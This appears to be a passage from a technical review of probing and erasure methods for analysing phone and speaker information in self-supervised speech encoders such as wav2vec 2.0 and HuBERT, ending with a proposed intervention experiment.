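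Unlike a frame probe, a recogniser can also combine neighbouring frames and, in SUPERB, all the layers. Wav2vec 2.0 Base has a word error rate of 6.43% in SUPERB, almost the same as HuBERT Base's 6.42%, even though phone probes are much less accurate on wav2vec 2.0's last layer than on its middle ones. Anyone choosing an encoder for a recogniser should therefore use a phone probe to narrow down the layers, then train a small recogniser on each candidate encoder with speech from the intended setting.

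## Whether the encoder relies on what the probe finds

Probe accuracy is evidence only of *readout*, which means that a classifier can tell from a vector which phone its frame belongs to. Readout is enough for choosing a layer or an encoder by its phone score, but researchers describing how encoders work often claim contribution or use as well. *Contribution* means that differences between phones account for much of the variation among the vectors. *Use* means that later computation, in the encoder or in a system built on it, would change if the phone information changed.

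Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first averages +1 for one phone and −1 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each phone. The second has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to the phone. A linear probe makes almost no errors, yet the difference between the phones accounts for only about 1% of the total variance. If the next layer's weights for the first number are all zero, the encoder does not use this difference.

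### How much phones contribute to the vectors

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) first trained ordinary linear probes on single frames of wav2vec 2.0 Base. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of frames classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. At the best layer for each task, accuracy was 94.5% for speakers and 70.3% for phones. These figures don't show which property matters more to the encoder, because the tasks differ in classes and difficulty and the figures come from different layers. Phone accuracy peaked at layer 9, where the speaker probe reached 63.6%, and speaker accuracy peaked at layer 12, where the phone probe reached 46.3%.

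Shen and colleagues then reversed the direction of the prediction. Their encoding probe is a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) that predicts the encoder's vector from known properties of the frame:

- acoustics, 25 measurements that include pitch, loudness and some MFCCs;
- phonetics, the probability of each phone at that moment, as estimated by separate software;
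- the speaker's identity;
- grammatical features of the word, and a vector that stands for the word itself.

The score is the unexplained variance, the squared prediction error divided by the total variance of the vectors. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction no better than using the average vector. To measure a property's contribution, Shen and colleagues removed its features, refitted the regression and recorded how much the unexplained variance rose. They used about 230,000 frames from LibriSpeech's 100-hour subset, which is part of wav2vec 2.0's pretraining audio.

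In the pretrained encoder, removing either the acoustic or the phonetic features raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker labels did. Speaker identity therefore contributed less, even though it had the higher probe score. In a version fine-tuned for speech recognition, speaker identity contributed even less, and phonetic features mattered more in the upper layers.

The contrast was sharpest in a version fine-tuned to identify speakers. From about layer 7 upward, removing the phonetic or acoustic features made almost no difference, while removing the speaker labels pushed the unexplained variance close to 1. Yet ordinary probes still classified phones in those layers better than always guessing the most common one.

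The rise in unexplained variance after removing a set of features measures only what the other sets cannot explain. Suppose acoustics alone explain 40% of the variance, phonetics alone 35%, and the two together 50%. Removing acoustics raises unexplained variance by 15 points, and removing phonetics raises it by 10. The remaining 25 points, which either set could explain, are credited to neither. Phones have characteristic acoustics, so this method probably understates their contribution. It understates the contribution of speaker labels less, because a linear classifier given a frame's acoustic and phonetic features identified the speaker only 7.1% of the time.

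The number of features also affects their measured contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the 100 numbers that describe each word to 25, the word features kept about 57% of their measured contribution, and with 10 numbers they kept about 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore advise caution in ranking different kinds of features, and have more confidence in comparing the same kind across encoders. They also call the method "observational rather than interventional", since it measures statistical association and can't show what role a property plays in the encoder's computation.

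### Speaker and phone directions

The geometry of the vectors helps explain how a property can be easy to read and still contribute little. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater averaged all the frames of each phone to get its centroid, then applied principal component analysis to the 39 phone centroids to find the directions along which phones differ most. They found speaker directions the same way, using 40 speaker centroids.

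Liu, Tang and Goldwater compared each of the top 20 speaker directions in a large CPC encoder with the phone direction closest to it. The cosine between them averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26, so the directions were nearly orthogonal, meaning that moving along one barely changes the position along the other. However, two unrelated sets of directions in a 512-dimensional space would average roughly 0.1 on this measure. The stronger evidence that training separates the directions is that the main speaker and phone directions of an untrained CPC are aligned.

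They also averaged the representations for each combination of speaker and phone. Of the 13 directions with the most variance among these averages, ten matched only phone directions, two matched both kinds and one matched only a speaker direction. Speakers therefore accounted for much less of the variation than phones, yet a linear probe misidentified the speaker in only 0.45% of frames. This is in line with the near-perfect speaker accuracy of the original CPC.

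To remove a direction *v* of length 1 from a vector *z*, a program computes

*z*′ = *z* − (*z*·*v*)*v*,

which sets the vector's position along *v* to zero. After Liu, Tang and Goldwater removed all 40 speaker directions and retrained the probes, the speaker error rose from 0.45% to 82.3%. The phone error went only from 25.2% to 25.4%. Guessing among 40 speakers would give an error of 97.5%, so some speaker information remained.

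*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* examines which geometric properties are associated with high phone accuracy. A set of points is isotropic if it spreads equally in all directions. The study measures the isotropy of centroids by removing their principal directions one at a time and tracking how much variance is left. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the variance along direction *i*, the score equals ½(1 − Σ*p*ᵢ²). The score is 0.33 for three directions with equal shares and 0.17 for shares of 80%, 15% and 5%.

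Across all layers of all models, the rank correlation between this score for phone centroids and linear probe accuracy was 0.94. Part of that correlation comes from pooling very different models, including untrained ones; within single trained encoders, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.9. Phone accuracy also correlated with orthogonality between phone and speaker centroids, but less strongly, at 0.54 across the pooled layers. The isotropy of individual frames, as opposed to the centroids, correlated significantly with phone accuracy in only two of the six trained encoders.

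One would expect this correlation from how linear probes work. If the 39 phone centroids lie close to a single line, neighbouring phones crowd together and ordinary variation makes them overlap. Spreading the centroids over more directions leaves more room between them. Isotropy does not fully explain probe accuracy, because shrinking all the centroids toward their common average makes the phones harder to separate without changing the isotropy score. The result shows when a probe will succeed, but not whether the encoder's next layer depends on the same arrangement.

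### Erasing a property

To show that an encoder uses what a probe finds, a researcher has to change the encoder's vectors and measure the effect on the rest of the system. Elazar and colleagues introduced one such method for text models in 2021, called amnesic probing. A researcher removes a property, such as part of speech, from a model's internal vectors and checks whether the model then predicts words less well. If its predictions barely change, the model probably didn't need the property in that form, even if a probe could read it accurately.

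The result of amnesic probing depends on how the researcher removes the property. The method originally used iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses and repeats the process on what is left. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two newer methods. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the class averages. LEACE also makes the class averages equal, but first rescales the space to account for how the vectors vary. Unlike INLP, both improved the ability to explain the model's behaviour and passed control tests in two settings.

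Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, showed how much the method matters for phones. They estimated phone directions in layer 11 of HuBERT from 40 LibriSpeech speakers, then trained new linear probes on 40 other speakers, using either those directions alone or only what remained after removing them. A probe on the full vectors reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 7.8% for always guessing the most common phone.

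| Directions | Probe on these directions alone (%) | Probe after removing them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.9 | 87.6 |
| Weights of a linear phone probe | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| Principal directions of the phone centroids | 76.6 | 29.6 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 |

The directions a probe uses are sufficient for classifying phones but not necessary. Removing all of them lowered a new probe's accuracy by only 2.2 points. Naowarat and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors contain redundant information, so an analysis of the probe's weights describes only one of several sets of directions that can be used to classify phones.

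For example, suppose the averages of two phones are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first number and 0.3 for the second. The best linear probe gives the less noisy first number nine times the weight of the second. A new probe trained after removing this probe's direction relies mostly on the second number and misclassifies only about 0.15% of frames. Removing the direction between the two averages works better because both phones then have the same average, so the lowest-loss linear probe can only guess from how often each phone occurs.

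This guarantee holds only for the data used to find the directions. On new speakers the phone averages no longer coincide exactly, and a probe still scored 29.6% after LEACE, almost four times the baseline. Phones with equal averages can also differ in how spread out their vectors are. A linear probe can't use that difference, but the encoder's later layers are nonlinear and might.

### When removal changes nothing, or too much

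Redundancy makes a null result hard to interpret. If a researcher removes the probe's 39 directions from layer 11 and a recogniser works as well as before, the recogniser may have used the information that remained. Choi and colleagues found that a frame's vector also contains features of the previous and next phones, along separate directions. Erasing the current phone from every frame can therefore leave information about it in neighbouring frames, and an attention layer could recover it.

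*ACES* (2026) estimates the directions that distinguish accents in a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and removes them while the recogniser runs. This did not shrink the difference in performance between accents. The accent directions may not have contributed to the errors, or accent information may have remained available in other parts of the vectors.

A positive result has the opposite problem, since removing one property can damage another. If the difference between two values of another property lies at an angle with cosine *c* to the removed direction, the removal shortens it to √(1 − *c*²) of its length. A cosine of 0.13 leaves 99% of the length, and 0.6 leaves 80%. Naowarat and colleagues measured such damage in BERT's vectors for short biographies, where gender and profession are correlated. Erasing profession with LEACE raised a gender probe's error from 0.9% to 15.1%. In HuBERT, erasing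 phones raised the speaker error only from 20.1% to 21.2%, while removing random directions raised it to 22.5%.

Phone information is harder to separate from word information than from speaker information, because a word partly consists of its phones. Huo and Dunbar faced this problem when they subtracted phoneme averages from HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 vectors. To avoid removing word identity too, they left frames from single-phoneme words out of the averages, and some phoneme information survived the subtraction. When they included those frames, a phoneme probe scored below 16% in layers 1 to 10, but the subtraction could then also remove word identity.

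Subtracting a different average vector for each phoneme label can add information about the label to the data. At HuBERT's last convolutional layer, the phoneme probe's accuracy rose from 46% to 78% after the subtraction. Any error in the subtracted average differs from phoneme to phoneme, and where the vectors vary little, that error can clearly mark the label. Projections such as LEACE apply the same operation to every vector, so they can't add label information this way.

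### Changing phone information in speech networks

In the study that introduced arithmetic on phone vectors, Choi and colleagues also edited the vectors from WavLM's last layer. To get a voicing direction, for instance, they subtracted the average vector of unvoiced consonants from that of voiced ones. They multiplied this direction by a factor λ between −5 and 5 and added it to the frames of one phone. A vocoder, a separate network they had trained to turn WavLM's vectors back into sound, then produced the altered speech. They did this for 3,000 TIMIT utterances per feature and measured the acoustics of the resulting speech.

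For all eight features tested, the acoustic measurements changed in the direction phonetics predicts. Adding more of the voicing direction to a [b] made voicing start earlier, and adding the nasal direction weakened the burst and produced a low murmur. The changes were mostly gradual, so the directions do more than separate two categories. The vocoder uses these directions, but whether WavLM does is untested, because the edit came after its last layer.

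Huo and Dunbar tested the effect of removing phoneme information on another kind of system, an algorithm for finding words in unlabelled speech. It places boundaries where HuBERT's layer 9 vectors change sharply, then clusters the stretches between them. With the settings from earlier work, subtracting phoneme averages improved the normalised edit distance, which measures how much the pronunciations within a cluster differ, from 0.508 to 0.463. Subtracting the averages of three-phoneme sequences worsened it to 0.556. The algorithm did better without information about individual phonemes, even though a probe can easily read that information from the original vectors.

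Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, deleted units from MelHuBERT, a relative of HuBERT. They first identified feedforward units specific to groups of phones, pitch ranges or genders, counting a unit as active if it was among the top 1% in its layer for that frame. They then deleted about 80% of the feedforward units and continued pretraining until the network stopped improving. Phone recognition, speaker identification and pitch reconstruction held up better when they spared the identified units than when they spared the units with the largest weights.

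This shows that the units are useful to keep, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the phone units. Lin and colleagues protected the units for all three properties together, and the network could have reorganised during further training. They tested gender more directly by taking a version fine-tuned to identify speakers and setting the output weights of the units specific to female voices to zero. Errors rose by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. Doing the same with the male units raised errors by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women. The same test for phones would switch off the units for, say, vowels and measure the errors of a phone recogniser.

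Swapping information can disrupt a network less than erasing it, because the edited state still resembles one the network could produce. Pouw and colleagues used swaps to trace how a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser restores altered consonants. In one pair of recordings, the recogniser transcribed "thim packet" as "thin packet" but transcribed "thim leaflet" as spoken. Swapping internal states between such recordings can reveal which parts of the network carry the context that leads it to transcribe an "n".

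*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) applies the idea to single phonemes in a network that repeats words given as phoneme symbols rather than sound. It edits the encoder's state to replace one phoneme of a word with another, then checks whether the frozen decoder produces the altered word. The study first confirms that the network repeats both the original and the altered word correctly, so a failure can be attributed to the edit.

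### A test for phone directions

HuBERT is convenient for a direct test because its pretraining loss measures how well it predicts the cluster numbers of masked frames. A researcher could use LEACE to estimate the phone directions at layer 6 from one group of speakers, then remove those directions from every layer 6 frame for a different group, run layers 7 to 12 unchanged and measure the loss. The researcher should remove only each vector's deviation from the overall average along those directions, so that the vectors passed to the later layers keep their usual mean.

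A recogniser trained on the intact vectors provides a second measurement, in word or phone errors. Its weights should stay fixed, because a recogniser retrained after the removal can learn to use whatever phone information is left, and the experiment then measures readout again.

Any removal may raise the loss a little, so the researcher should compare the result with a control that removes the same number of directions, with about the same variance, chosen without regard to phones. The researcher also needs to check how well a new probe reads phones from the edited vectors, ideally with both a linear probe and one with a hidden layer, and from neighbouring frames as well as the current one.

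| New phone probe after removal | Loss compared with the control removal | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Near the majority baseline | Clearly higher | Later layers use phone information, or something closely tied to it |
| Near the majority baseline | About the same | Later layers don't need the phone information that the probes could read at this layer |
| Still accurate | Clearly higher | Later layers use the removed directions, although the phones remain readable elsewhere |
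| Still accurate | About the same | None, because the later layers may use the remaining phone information |

If the loss is clearly higher, repeating the test with word directions that exclude single-phoneme words would help show whether the increase came from phones or from the words they make up. Running the test at several layers would also show where the dependence begins, which may not be the layer with the best probe score.
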